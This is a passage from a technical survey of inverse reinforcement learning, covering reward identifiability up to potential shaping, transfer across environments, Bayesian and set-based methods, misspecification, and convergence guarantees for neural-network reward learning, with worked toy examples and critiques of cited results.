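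Suppose an algorithm returns a reward function that assigns 0.9 to choosing door a and zero to both rooms. Door a is still worth 0.9 more than door b, so both experts would behave as before. If the rooms are then swapped, door b is optimal under the true reward, but door a is still optimal under the learned reward, even though it now leads to the room where the true reward is zero.

The learned reward is a shaped version of the true one. Potential shaping gives every state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

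γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

to the reward for each action in s, where s′ is the next state. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount. In the house, a potential of 1 in X and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 to door a and takes 1 away from room X.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. This is consistent with the swapped rooms because the rewards in their theorem may depend on the next state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. A bonus of 0.9 for entering X would move to door b along with the room and leave the optimal policy unchanged, whereas a reward that depends only on the state and the action would keep the bonus on door a.

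### What one environment determines

For a soft-optimal expert, Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards fit. Take the expert's policy π, the temperature β and any function v of the state. Then

R(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes π the soft-optimal policy, with v as its value function, and no other rewards do. The policy contains no information about v. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. Any two solutions differ by potential shaping, a result that Skalse and colleagues also obtained in their comparison of different kinds of training data.

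The house has four unknown rewards: r_a and r_b for choosing a door, and r_X and r_Y for being in a room. The expert's 71% gives one equation,

(r_a − r_b) + 0.9(r_X − r_Y) = 0.9,

which leaves three numbers free, one for each state. An expert who never errs reveals even less. Door a must then be at least as good as door b, so the left side only has to be zero or more, and a reward of zero everywhere fits.

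If v is zero, the reward is ln 0.71, or −0.34, for door a, −1.24 for door b, and zero for the rooms. This reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose 1/n rates appear in the previous section, prove that min-max inverse reinforcement learning over rewards of this form is equivalent to copying the expert's actions by maximum likelihood. After the swap, a learner with this reward would still take door a 71% of the time, while the expert would take it 29%. So a method that can represent any reward may have learned nothing more than a copied policy contains.

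Assuming that rewards depend only on the state can resolve the ambiguity. Choosing a door then gives no reward by itself, so r_a = r_b and the equation gives r_X − r_Y = 1. AIRL, an adversarial method covered later, relies on this restriction. If the expert enjoys walking through door a, the restriction produces a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

### A second environment, or a deadline

The swapped house supplies another equation from the same expert:

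(r_a − r_b) − 0.9(r_X − r_Y) = −0.9.

Together the two equations give r_a = r_b and r_X − r_Y = 1, which excludes the shaped reward. Observing an expert with the same reward but a discount of 0.5 in the original house would give the same result. The shaped reward places the value at the moment of choice and the true reward places it one step later, so changing the discount affects them differently.

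Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two soft-optimal experts share a reward but differ in discount or dynamics, and their environments are different enough, the reward is determined up to an additive constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues study the same two-expert setting in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The test known from their work stacks the two environments' transition equations into one matrix and requires its rank to be one less than twice the number of states.

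The two houses fail that test. Adding the same amount to the reward in both rooms doesn't change the expert's behaviour in either house, because he spends every second step in a room whatever he does. A third house removes the ambiguity if door a leads to X and door b is jammed, so that choosing b leaves him in the hall. Under the true reward he takes door a 55% of the time. If the reward in both rooms were 1 higher, he would take it 68% of the time. This example needs three environments only because the rooms offer no choices. With at least two actions in every state, two environments give enough equations if the equations are independent.

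A deadline can replace the second environment. At the last choice before the visit ends, the expert has no time left to collect anything in a room. Under the true reward, a soft-optimal expert is then indifferent and takes each door half the time, whereas under the shaped reward he would still take door a 71% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) proved that a deadline can make the reward identifiable in environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes and a known final reward. The reward must not change over time, and there must be some number of steps after which the expert could be in any state. The house fails the second condition because he is always in the hall on even steps and in a room on odd ones. If he can also wait in the hall, the house meets the condition, and two decisions are enough to determine all the rewards up to a constant.

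All of these theorems assume that the expert's exact action probabilities are known and that the expert is soft-optimal, with a known temperature and discount. Under those assumptions they are recovery guarantees, unlike any result in the earlier sections.

### From recovery to transfer

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that a recovered reward transfers exactly to a set of environments containing all small variations of some environment if and only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Recovering the reward up to shaping is therefore not enough, even though the result looks perfect in the original environment.

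The same paper shows that recovery up to shaping depends on the entropy bonus, which keeps every action's probability above zero. Some other ways of encouraging randomness let probabilities fall to zero, and then more rewards fit the expert's behavior. Safety limits on the expert also let more rewards fit. Suppose a house rule allows the soft-optimal expert into room X on at most half of his visits. Without the rule he would go there 71% of the time, so with it he goes exactly half the time. Mathematically, he behaves as if a penalty of 1 cancelled X's reward of 1. An algorithm that isn't given the rule infers that X and Y are equally good. If someone lifts the rule, the algorithm still predicts 50%, but the expert goes back to 71%.

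With finite data, even two environments that pass the rank test may be nearly useless for identifying the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which has reward 1. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action has a tiny effect in one state. These environments pass the rank test, but both experts are also almost optimal for the true reward with its sign reversed. In a third environment, where the actions determine whether the agent stays in the rewarded state, the soft-optimal expert leaves that state 34% of the time and a learner with the reversed reward leaves it 64% of the time.

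Suppose the second two-door house is like the first, except that door a leads to Y on one visit in a hundred. The two equations are independent, so exact probabilities would give r_X − r_Y = 1. But with 10,000 observed choices in each house, the standard error of r_X − r_Y is about 3.5, too large to establish even its sign. With the rooms fully swapped in the second house, the same number of choices gives a standard error of 0.017. Matching that precision with the nearly identical house would take about 40,000 times as many choices. Cao and colleagues warned that their result is only as stable as the system of equations behind it.

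Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how far apart two environments' sets of shaping changes are. If the angles between two training environments are large enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer with bounded loss to any dynamics. Demonstrations in a single environment are enough for a reward to transfer to slightly changed versions of that environment. This fits the example, where door a would still be the best choice under both the true reward and the shaped one if it led to Y on one visit in ten.

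### Choosing where to watch the expert

If environments differ in what they reveal, the learner should choose which ones to learn from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this that assumes a linear reward. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would add the most information, given what earlier demonstrations have revealed. It measures information by the curvature of the min-max objective, which is zero in the directions that shaping leaves undetermined.

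Their theorem is a transfer guarantee. After the initial phase, the worst loss across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments reveal, not on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the available set, there is a second error term if good behaviour depends on something that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations do not shrink this term. For example, no number of demonstrations in the original and swapped houses would reveal the level of the rooms relative to the hall, which matters in the house with the jammed door.

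In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, trained on 100 demonstrations from sets of ten, and measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had never seen. The sets in the left column were all about equally different from each other, while those in the right column varied widely in how different they were:

| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
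|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen environments, with initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

(The losses are multiplied by 100.) The bottom two rows go against the usual argument for learning a reward, because a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a copied policy. The learned reward did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

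Although the variant that skips the initial phase has no guarantee, it did best in both columns, so the theory is conservative here. In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, that variant needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, where a soft-optimal expert wanders at random and so shows that none of the squares he can reach is better than another.

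These experiments test the theorem fairly but provide only weak evidence about anything else, because the experts were simulated, soft-optimal for a known reward, and had the temperature that the algorithm assumed. The method also requires someone who can easily rearrange the environment, which may be realistic in a robotics laboratory but not when the experts are taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

### Keeping every reward that fits

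*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) estimates the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal, instead of choosing one. The expert in this paper maximises reward with no entropy bonus, so for any reward in the set, the set also contains all its shaped versions and any version that lowers the reward of actions the expert never takes.

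They count an estimated set as accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set has one within ε of it in the estimated set, and the reverse. For a task of T steps with S states and A actions, where the dynamics may change from step to step, any method needs a number of samples of order at least

(T³SA/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S)

in the worst case to achieve this with probability 1 − δ. Sampling every state and action equally often is enough to match the bound, apart from logarithms. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = δ = 0.01, the expression comes to about three trillion. The main proofs take the expert's policy as known, so this is the cost of learning how the environment works, not of learning what the expert wants. The learner must also be able to try any action in any state, which a set of recordings doesn't allow.

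Common restrictions on the reward break the guarantee. Suppose door a leads to state X 51% of the time and door b 50% of the time, both lead to state Y otherwise, and the expert takes door a. If rewards depend only on the state, X must be at least as good as Y. A learner who estimates 49% for door a concludes the opposite, so a tiny error in the dynamics greatly changes the estimated set of rewards. Metelli and colleagues show similar jumps for rewards that stay the same over time and for rewards that must put the expert ahead by a fixed margin. They add that this is a limit of estimating the set through the dynamics and doesn't prove that state-only rewards are unlearnable.

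A set of rewards is an incomplete answer for anyone who has to act, because the guarantee is only that some reward in the estimated set is near the true one, and it doesn't identify which. In the swapped house, the set contains rewards that favour each door. The designer usefully learns that the demonstrations don't settle the question, but still doesn't know which door to open. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to any particular rule for selecting a reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) analyse one such rule for soft-optimal experts, which uses least squares to pick a single compatible reward. They prove error bounds for estimating that reward, and note that the rule selects a representative without removing the ambiguity.

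### Several imperfect demonstrators

The set approach can also work without an optimal expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer can limit how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their limit when judged by that reward. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow.

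They prove two bounds on how badly an optimal expert could do under the rewards that remain. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert and their stated limits are small. The second requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would exceed his limit under it, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. They also construct cases in which the first bound goes to zero, but maximum entropy with a separate temperature for each demonstrator and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both keep an error of fixed size.

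At best, the method recovers rewards that would also be consistent with an optimal expert's demonstrations, so the ambiguity among those rewards remains. A constant reward satisfies any upper limit on the demonstrators' shortfall, so Kim and colleagues add conditions to deal with such cases.

Finding the true reward also depends on the stated limits being correct. If a designer says that a driver is at most 0.1 below the best route and he is really 0.2 below it, the true reward is excluded, and adding more drivers won't bring it back. The paper's experiments, on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, agree with the theory. But to set reliable limits for real people, a designer would probably need to know a good deal about the reward already.

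### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Bayesian methods represent the ambiguity as a probability distribution over rewards. The designer starts with a prior probability for each reward, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescales the results to get the posterior. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used the same exponential rule as Neu and Szepesvári for the probability of the demonstrations.

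The posterior rarely has a formula, so a program samples from it by a random walk through the space of rewards. Such a method can "converge" in two senses. In the first, the sampler converges if its samples follow the posterior after enough steps. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, for a uniform prior over sufficiently small rewards in N states, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the posterior grows as N² ln(1/ε). This is closest to an optimisation guarantee, since it concerns the computation and would hold for any demonstrations, however few or misleading. In the second sense, the posterior converges to the truth if it concentrates on the true reward as demonstrations accumulate. More computation cannot make this happen when several rewards fit equally well.

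In the two-door house, the posterior never narrows to a single reward function, even if the soft-optimal expert is watched forever. If each of the four rewards has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that satisfy the one equation, and their relative probabilities remain those of the prior. On average, it attributes about 0.50 to choosing door a and 0.45 to the difference between the rooms. If the rooms are then swapped, the posterior gives a 52% chance that door a is better, and the average reward favours door a by 0.09, although the expert would choose door b.

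If the designer instead believes that choosing a door rarely gives any reward by itself, and gives those two rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior puts 99.9% on door b. The demonstrations are identical, so the difference comes from the prior. I think most people would find the second prior more sensible for houses, but that judgement comes from knowing about houses. The Bayesian method does show the designer how uncertain the result is. A figure of 52% is a reason to look for more evidence before acting, whereas a method that returns a single reward gives no such signal.

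### When the model of the expert is wrong

The results so far are for algorithms that know how the expert turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the algorithm's model of the expert is wrong. They call a model robust to a given error if the algorithm still infers a reward equivalent to the true one, where "equivalent" can mean, for example, having the same optimal policies in the same environment.

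They find that the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no errors of this kind. For example, the taxi driver's 4–4–2 split led the first hand-run loop to a reward of zero. The exponential rule based on optimal values tolerates much more. Its inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the expert gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. For both this rule and the soft-optimal model, a wrong temperature only multiplies the reward by a constant.

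The tolerance covers only the optimal policy in one environment. Suppose a different driver prefers route A to B and B to C, but takes A on 80% of trips and otherwise picks B or C at random. The exponential rule, with a separate reward for each route, correctly ranks A first. But it gives B and C equal rewards because they appear equally often, so when the landslide closes A, the learned rewards don't favor B over C.

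None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. Suppose that, in a single visit, door a leads to room X, which gives a reward of 1 at the next step, and door b leads down a corridor to room Z, which gives 1.5 one step later. A soft-optimal expert with a discount of 0.4 values the doors at 0.40 and 0.24, so he leans towards door a. To match this difference of 0.16, an algorithm that knows the reward for X but assumes a discount of 0.9 solves 0.9 − 0.81z = 0.16 and concludes that the reward for Z is 0.91. If someone then moves Z next to the hall, the expert prefers Z, but the learned reward is higher for X. An expert's false belief about the environment is a case of wrong dynamics. If he doesn't know that rooms X and Y have been swapped, he goes through door a looking for X and finds Y. An algorithm that assumes he knew about the swap concludes that he likes Y.

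In a 2024 sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate measure the errors and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large ones. The exponential rule illustrates part of the difficulty. An expert who takes the better door 99.9% of the time and one who takes it 99.99% of the time differ in fewer than one choice in a thousand, but the reward difference between the doors is 6.9 for the first expert and 9.2 for the second.

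The transfer results don't contradict Skalse and Abate, because they bound lost performance, while Skalse and Abate compare the rewards themselves. Villin and colleagues state that if the temperature is wrong or the expert is misspecified in another way, their guarantees still hold with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour made a similar remark in 2024. This added error is on the same scale as lost performance, so an expert who is far from soft-optimal makes the bound too large to be informative. An error in the reward may reduce performance a little in one environment and a lot in another, as happened with the shaped reward.

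### Can the model of the expert be learned too?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both how an expert plans and what he wants, which would be the obvious remedy for a wrong model of the expert. They split an agent into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into a policy. Observation reveals only the policy, and many planner-reward pairs produce the same policy.

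An expert who always ends up in room X, in both the original house and the swapped one, may be a good planner who likes X. He may also hate X but plan so badly that he always picks the worst option, or he may go to X out of fixed habit and want nothing. Someone who wants to help him should lead him to X in the first case and keep him away from it in the second. Observing him in more houses would not show which description is right, because all three predict the same choice in every house.

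Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity can favour the sensible pair of planner and reward over some absurd pairs by at most a fixed amount. They use the standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair becomes a program for the policy with a fixed addition. No pair can therefore be shorter than the policy by more than a constant. But some absurd pairs are only a constant longer than the policy, such as a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.

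The theorem is correct, but people sometimes read too much into it. The constant depends on the programming language and may be large enough to matter. The theorem also doesn't show that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that informally, on the grounds that a true account of human biases and preferences contains more information than the behaviour does. They conclude that some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want has to come from outside the behaviour, not that preferences are unknowable.

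The assumption can be weak. In the house example, knowing only that the expert would rather be paid than not rules out the perfectly bad planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning. To separate the planner from the reward, they either assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal or supplied the true rewards for some of the tasks. Learning the planner led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and that loss was much larger than the gain.

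## Neural-network rewards fitted by maximum likelihood: stationary points and global optima

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has listed in advance. The example of the road past the school showed the problems a missing feature can cause. A neural network can build its own features from raw inputs, such as a robot's joint angles. But its output isn't linear in its weights, so the convexity proofs, which depend on that linearity, don't apply.

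*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) kept the maximum entropy objective but replaced the linear reward with a neural network. Like the linear method, it solves the decision problem again after every change to the reward. f-IRL (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) trains a reward that depends only on the state, adjusting it until the learner visits each state about as often as the expert does. The support for both methods is experimental. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) note that f-IRL had no convergence guarantee. To their knowledge, their theorem was the first finite-time guarantee for nonlinear rewards, which implies that deep maximum entropy had no such guarantee either.

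Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, argue that one version of f-IRL follows the same gradient as maximum likelihood, so the results below might also apply to it. However, their derivation equates the average covariance within single trajectories with the covariance over all states. When each trajectory is a single choice, the covariance within it is always zero, while the covariance over all states usually isn't.

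### Two perfect fits with a worse one halfway

A very small network is enough to break convexity on the taxi driver's trips. Let a route with features f have the reward

r(f) = v tanh(u·f),

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and the weights are a number v and a vector u. With u = (1, 1) and v of about 7.1, routes A and B are worth 5.41 and C is worth 4.72. The difference is ln 2, so the soft-optimal learner reproduces the driver's 40%, 40% and 20% exactly.

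Reversing the sign of every weight gives the same reward, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Halfway between these two perfect fits, all the weights are zero and so is the reward. The learner then picks routes at random, and the average negative log-likelihood rises from 1.055 to 1.099. The negative log-likelihood is therefore not convex in the weights, because a convex function can't be higher halfway between two of its minima.

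The halfway point, where u and v are both zero, is also a stationary point, because changing either one alone leaves the reward at zero. It is a saddle point, which a random start would probably avoid, but a proof that the gradient goes to zero doesn't rule out convergence to it.

For any differentiable reward with parameters θ, the gradient of the expected log-likelihood L is

∇L(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_learner[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)],

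where the learner follows the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. With a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector, so a zero gradient means that the features match. With a network whose last layer is a weighted sum, part of ∇r consists of the outputs of the last hidden layer. At a stationary point, the learner therefore matches the expert's average on features that the network has made up. This gives a performance guarantee only if the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of those same features. In the tiny network with zero weights, the single hidden feature is zero on every route, so any policy matches it.

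### One policy step, one reward step

The algorithm that Zeng and colleagues analyse, called ML-IRL, never solves the decision problem in full. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the soft value Q(s, a) of every action under the current reward and policy, counting both future reward and the entropy bonus.
2. It makes each action's new probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. It draws one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy.
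4. It adds up γᵗ∇r along each trajectory and subtracts the learner's total from the expert's, which gives an estimate g of the gradient.
5. It replaces θ by θ + αg.

As in Renard and colleagues' algorithm for linear rewards, the reward has to change slowly relative to the policy. Each policy step shrinks the error in the soft values by a factor of γ, while each reward step adds an error proportional to the change in θ.

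For a run of K rounds with α proportional to 1/K^σ, where σ is between 0 and 1, the theorem gives two rates:

average policy error = O(1/K) + O(1/K^σ),

average squared length of ∇L = O(1/K^σ) + O(1/K^(1−σ)) + O(1/K).

The policy error is the largest gap between the log probabilities of the current policy and those of the soft-optimal one. With σ = ½, both this error and the squared length of the gradient fall as 1/√K. Zeng and colleagues write that reaching accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, where ε is the squared length of the gradient. Making the gradient itself ten times shorter therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The result is an average over all rounds, so it doesn't guarantee that the last reward is good.

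The theorem assumes that the soft values in step 1 are exact. It also assumes that under every policy, the probability of being in each state converges quickly to a long-run value. The two-door house violates this assumption because the expert alternates between the hall and a room. The gradient of the reward must also be bounded and change at a bounded rate for all weights.

The constants can still be large under these conditions. If γ = 0.99 and reward gradients have length at most 1, the inequalities in the proof guarantee an eventual policy error below 0.1 only when α is at most about 1/80,000,000.

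When the reward is linear, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood is the dual of the maximum entropy problem, so every stationary point is a global optimum. The earlier example of a non-convex likelihood doesn't contradict this, because the theorem's objective assumes unlimited demonstrations. With a finite set of demonstrations, step 4 follows the gradient of the convex min-max objective. A global optimum may still not be unique. In the two-door house, for example, the true reward and the shaped reward are both optimal.

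### Robots with one demonstration

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each method saw one expert trajectory, and the scores are averages over six runs. One version of ML-IRL learned a reward over states only, which needs no record of the expert's actions, and the other learned a reward over states and actions:

| Task | f-IRL | ML-IRL, states only | ML-IRL, states and actions | Expert |
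|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Copying the expert's actions directly failed badly, with scores between −14 and 760. Unlike f-IRL, ML-IRL has a convergence proof, but its better version beat f-IRL by only 1% to 9%, and on most tasks the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. With ten trajectories, f-IRL was ahead on Hopper and Humanoid.

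The transfer test is more relevant to whether the learned reward can be trusted. The expert was a four-legged robot, and the new environment disabled two of its legs. Zeng and colleagues either moved the learned reward to the disabled robot or learned a new reward there from the old trajectories:

| Method | Reward moved | Reward learned again from the old trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 | −11.8 |
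| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.4 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 | 188.9 |
| ML-IRL, states only | 187.7 | 221.5 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.2 | 320.2 |

IQ-Learn's failure to transfer isn't surprising, because it stores the reward and the policy in one soft value function that depends on the original environment. ML-IRL's reward transferred better than the others, but training on it achieved only 59% of what training on the true reward did. No theorem in the paper predicts this result.

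ML-IRL also needs to run its policy in the environment throughout training. A 2023 follow-up by Zeng and colleagues, *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, instead learns a model of the environment from recordings and updates the policy cautiously.

### Networks wide enough to be almost linear

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, look for conditions under which a network's stationary points are global optima after all. Their reward has one layer of m hidden units,

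r(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x),

where x describes a state and an action. The signs bⱼ are random and fixed, and training changes only the vectors θⱼ. Each unit is on when θⱼ·x is positive and off otherwise. The idea is that in a very wide network, training moves each θⱼ so little that almost no unit switches. The reward then behaves like a weighted sum of fixed random features, and the linear argument works again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in θ up to an error of order 1/√m, so in the limit every stationary point is a global optimum.

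They also drop the need for exact soft values by using a second network to estimate them, with only one update per round. Convergence is much slower as a result. Bringing the squared gradient down to ε takes about 1/ε⁸ rounds, or 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. A nested version takes 1/ε⁴ rounds, but each round needs one more value update than the last, so the total is again about 1/ε⁸.

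The proof relies on these assumptions:

- **Width.** The error vanishes only as m goes to infinity. One term shrinks as m^(−1/4), which is 0.35 for 64 units and reaches 0.1 at 10,000 units, ignoring constants.
- **Initialisation.** The hidden weights of both networks start from independent normal draws, and the value network's weights must stay within a fixed distance of where they started.
- **Data coverage.** Inputs mustn't pile up near the boundaries where hidden units switch. The chance of falling within a distance ζ of such a boundary can be at most proportional to ζ. The nested version also needs exploration data in which every action has positive probability.
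- **Environment.** There are finitely many actions, inputs have length 1, and the long-run condition of Zeng and colleagues holds for every policy.
- **Value updates.** A further condition ensures that each update to the soft values brings them closer to a single solution. Zhang and colleagues themselves call it strong.

The factor 1/m in the reward causes a problem because it limits the length of ∇r to 1/√m, whatever the weights. For a single choice like the taxi driver's, the log-likelihood of a network with 10,000 units has a gradient of at most 0.02 everywhere, even at rewards that explain none of the observed behavior. Near-concavity and a small gradient together imply a nearly optimal reward only if the optimum is close, and under this scaling the optimum moves further away as the network widens. Analyses that treat wide networks as linear usually divide by √m instead, which avoids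 the problem, so the 1/m may be a mistake.

The same factor affects their result on how many demonstrations are enough. For γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 18 trajectories for 64 units and less than one for 1,000 units. The proof sketch also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the fitted reward as if it didn't depend on the data. The error is a loss of likelihood, so even a correct version of the result wouldn't guarantee recovery.

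In experiments with one trajectory and three runs per task, the single-loop algorithm scored 3,263 on Hopper, 5,075 on Half-Cheetah, 5,182 on Walker and 4,920 on Ant. The first three scores are higher than those of either version of ML-IRL in 2022. But the training procedure and network sizes are almost the same as in 2022, so the gain probably doesn't come from the new theory.

### Trust regions for rewards

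A vanishing gradient doesn't prevent the fit from getting worse along the way. Chen and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose likelihood never falls from one round to the next. They use a surrogate that scores a new reward against the old policy:

S(θ) = (expert's value under r_θ) − (old policy's value under r_θ),

where the old policy's value includes its entropy bonus. The surrogate equals the log-likelihood at the old parameters and has the same slope there. Let ε be the largest change in the reward of any state and action. Chen and colleagues prove that

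L(θ) ≥ S(θ) − Cε,

where C depends on the discount, the number of actions and the size of the rewards. Their procedure, trust region reward optimisation, finds the θ that maximises the right-hand side, then computes the optimal policy for the new reward and repeats. Since the right-hand side equals the current likelihood when θ doesn't change, its maximum can't be lower.

With the C in their theorem, however, the reward never changes. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing every reward by at most ε raises the surrogate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But C is larger than 2/(1 − γ)², so the penalty always exceeds the gain. In the two-door house with rewards between −1 and 1, the gain is at most 20ε and the penalty is about 111,000ε. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the method can stall if the right-hand side peaks at the old parameters, and they say that C is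 often too large. In fact the method stalls at every starting point, so the guarantee that the likelihood never falls holds only because the likelihood never changes.

Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much smaller, adaptive penalty that the theorem does not cover. The penalty increases when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and decreases when the reward has changed by much less than the target. PIRO measures this change as the square root of the summed squared differences in reward over a sample of states and actions.

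The results are nonetheless good. Averaged over five runs with one demonstration, PIRO scored 5,967 on Ant against 5,383 for ML-IRL, and 5,644 on Walker against 4,795. On Hopper the two scored about the same, and GAIL, an adversarial method, beat both. PIRO was weaker on harder tasks, scoring 254 against the expert's 1,063 with a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. To test transfer, Chen and colleagues added wind to a simulated moon landing. Their pictures show that a policy trained on the old reward still landed most of the time, but the paper gives no success rate.

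### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes a different route and doesn't fit the reward and policy together. It starts from the logarithm of the expert's policy, which, as in the two-door house, already fits a soft-optimal expert's behaviour. The remaining task is to choose among the shaped versions, which the designer does by fixing an average reward in each state:

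Σₐ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

The designer supplies both the weights μ and the averages g. For example, μ could put all its weight on "do nothing" and g could set that action's reward to zero. The method, called GenPQR, then has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, u(s, a).
2. Estimate the value Q of following μ when the reward is u − g, by repeated regression on recorded transitions.
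3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s)Q(s, a′) + g(s), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

With exact inputs and a known temperature, the method gives the only reward that fits both the expert and the normalisation. Whether this is the expert's own reward depends on the normalisation. In the two-door house, if the designer sets the reward for choosing door b and for both rooms to zero, the method returns a reward of 0.9 for door a, the shaped reward that fails when someone swaps the rooms. If the designer instead sets the reward for room X to 1, the method returns the true reward. Each room offers only one action, so the normalisation has to specify the room's reward, which the demonstrations do not provide.

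The error bound is

‖r* − r̂‖ ≤ √C₁ × [ error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂/(1 − γ)) × error in u ].

All errors are root-mean-square averages over the expert's states and actions. C₁ is the largest ratio between how often μ and the expert take an action, and C₂ also compares which states they reach. In the house, if μ gives each door a weight of one half, the bound multiplies the error in u by about 26, so an error of 0.01 in the log probabilities could become 0.26 in the reward. If μ puts all its weight on door b, C₂ is infinite and the bound is useless, because someone who always takes door b never reaches room X.

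With regression as the second step, the error falls as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of recorded transitions, but some error remains if the regression model can't represent the values. This result assumes that the expert takes every action with at least some minimum probability, so it doesn't apply to the driver who always takes A. It also assumes that the classifier and the regressions are accurate. If they are neural networks, fitting them is still a non-convex problem, but it is now an ordinary prediction problem, and the predictions can be checked on held-out data.

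The experiments used a simulated environment with a known reward, which allowed direct measurement of the error in the estimated reward. DeepPQR, the comparison method, relies on data about a single action whose reward is known. Over 100 runs with 200 trajectories each, the mean squared error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and the known action more common, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. Measuring this error gives better evidence about reward recovery than a robot's score does. However, the true reward satisfied the normalisation by construction, so the experiments don't test what happens when the designer chooses the wrong normalisation.

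### What the proofs cover and what the code ran

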